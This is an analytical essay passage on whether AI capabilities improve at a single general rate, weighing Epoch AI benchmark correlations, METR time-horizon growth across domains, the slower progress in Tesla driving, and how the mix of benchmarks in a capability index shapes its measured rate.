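Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the best evidence for a general rate. Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on more than a dozen benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics test therefore predicts its coding score almost as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test.

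If a single number captures a model's ability, the compute needed falls at the same rate for every task. In the equations of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods and data reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, regardless of the benchmark's difficulty or the chosen score. On this view, the widely varying rates for different thresholds are mostly noise around one true rate, and combining many benchmarks is the best way to reduce that noise.

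METR's estimates of time horizons on nine existing benchmarks offer some independent support. In science questions, mathematics contests, software and competitive programming, horizons had reached 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

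This distinction between level and rate matters because people often cite uneven abilities as evidence of uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures show large differences in ability at one time, but performance on all three kinds of task could be improving at the same rate.

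However, the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI warns that they partly reflect how far apart the models are in time. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and those two models would rank in the same order on almost any test. More importantly, a rank correlation doesn't measure how fast models improve. If five models come out a year apart and each beats the last at both mathematics and driving, the rank correlation is 1, even if the compute needed falls 50-fold a year for mathematics and 2-fold for driving.

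### Where progress differs

Driving seems to be an exception. METR found that the horizon on a set of mathematics contest problems doubled about every three months, so it grew about 16-fold a year. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used the average time between failures as the horizon. It doubled only about every 20 months, so it grew about 1.5-fold a year.

These rates measure improvement in performance by date, so they include the effect of larger training runs. Converting them into rates of compute reduction requires knowing how strongly each horizon responds to compute. For software tasks, Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon grew with training compute raised to the power of 0.45. If the same exponent applied to driving, 1.5-fold yearly growth in the horizon would need effective compute to grow only 2.5-fold a year, less than the fourfold yearly growth in training compute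 that Whitfill and colleagues assumed for language models. Driving methods can't have become worse, since old methods remain available, so either Tesla's training compute grew more slowly than fourfold a year or extra compute helps less with driving than with software tasks. The slow growth in performance therefore doesn't establish that the compute needed for a given standard of driving has fallen slowly.

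METR's growth rates also depend on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In its software tests, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model that completed one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks about 35% of the time. METR assumed the same pattern for benchmarks that published only overall scores. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, success actually fell much more sharply with length, so the assumption made horizons seem to grow faster than they did. For questions about videos, success barely depended on the video's length, so METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon.

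Progress appears to have sped up more in some areas than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. On three of them (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

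If training models on checkable answers caused much of this acceleration, the rate of compute reduction probably rose more for tasks with such answers than for others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's tests. The new set includes tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are again differences in level, and measuring a rate will require repeated tests.

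Naam argues that the rates differ too, at least between benchmarks and ordinary work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. In 2025, METR had left open whether performance on real work lagged behind benchmark performance by a constant factor or was falling further behind. Naam's comparison suggests it is falling further behind, but covers only four months and mostly one company.

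### The mix of benchmarks in an index

A capability index combines fast and slow domains into one score, so its rate depends on which benchmarks it includes. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41. To see how the mix can affect a rate, imagine a much simpler index that averages a mathematics score and a writing score, with a threshold of 60:

| Model | Training compute | Mathematics | Writing | Index |
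|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10^25 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Newer | 10^24 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The compute needed to reach an index score of 60 has fallen tenfold, but the compute needed to reach a writing score of 60 may not have fallen at all. The index would have shown less progress if it had included more writing tests, and more if it had included only mathematics tests.

Real models are less lopsided than this, as the correlations between benchmarks confirm. But Lewis argues that the correlations partly result from how people build benchmarks. Designers aim for tests that separate current models and those expected soon, so the tests and the models develop together. Lewis suggests that this could explain why the Epoch index and METR's time horizon, which people tend to treat as separate evidence, both show an acceleration in 2024. The index's method can distinguish faster progress from a change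 in the tests only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape as capability rises. Lewis doubts this, since real benchmarks fit that shape to varying degrees.

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics. Researchers could use them to estimate a rate for each domain from many of the same models, which would test the idea of a general rate more directly than correlations do. They would still need reliable figures for those models' training compute. Neither version covers work that a computer can't easily check.
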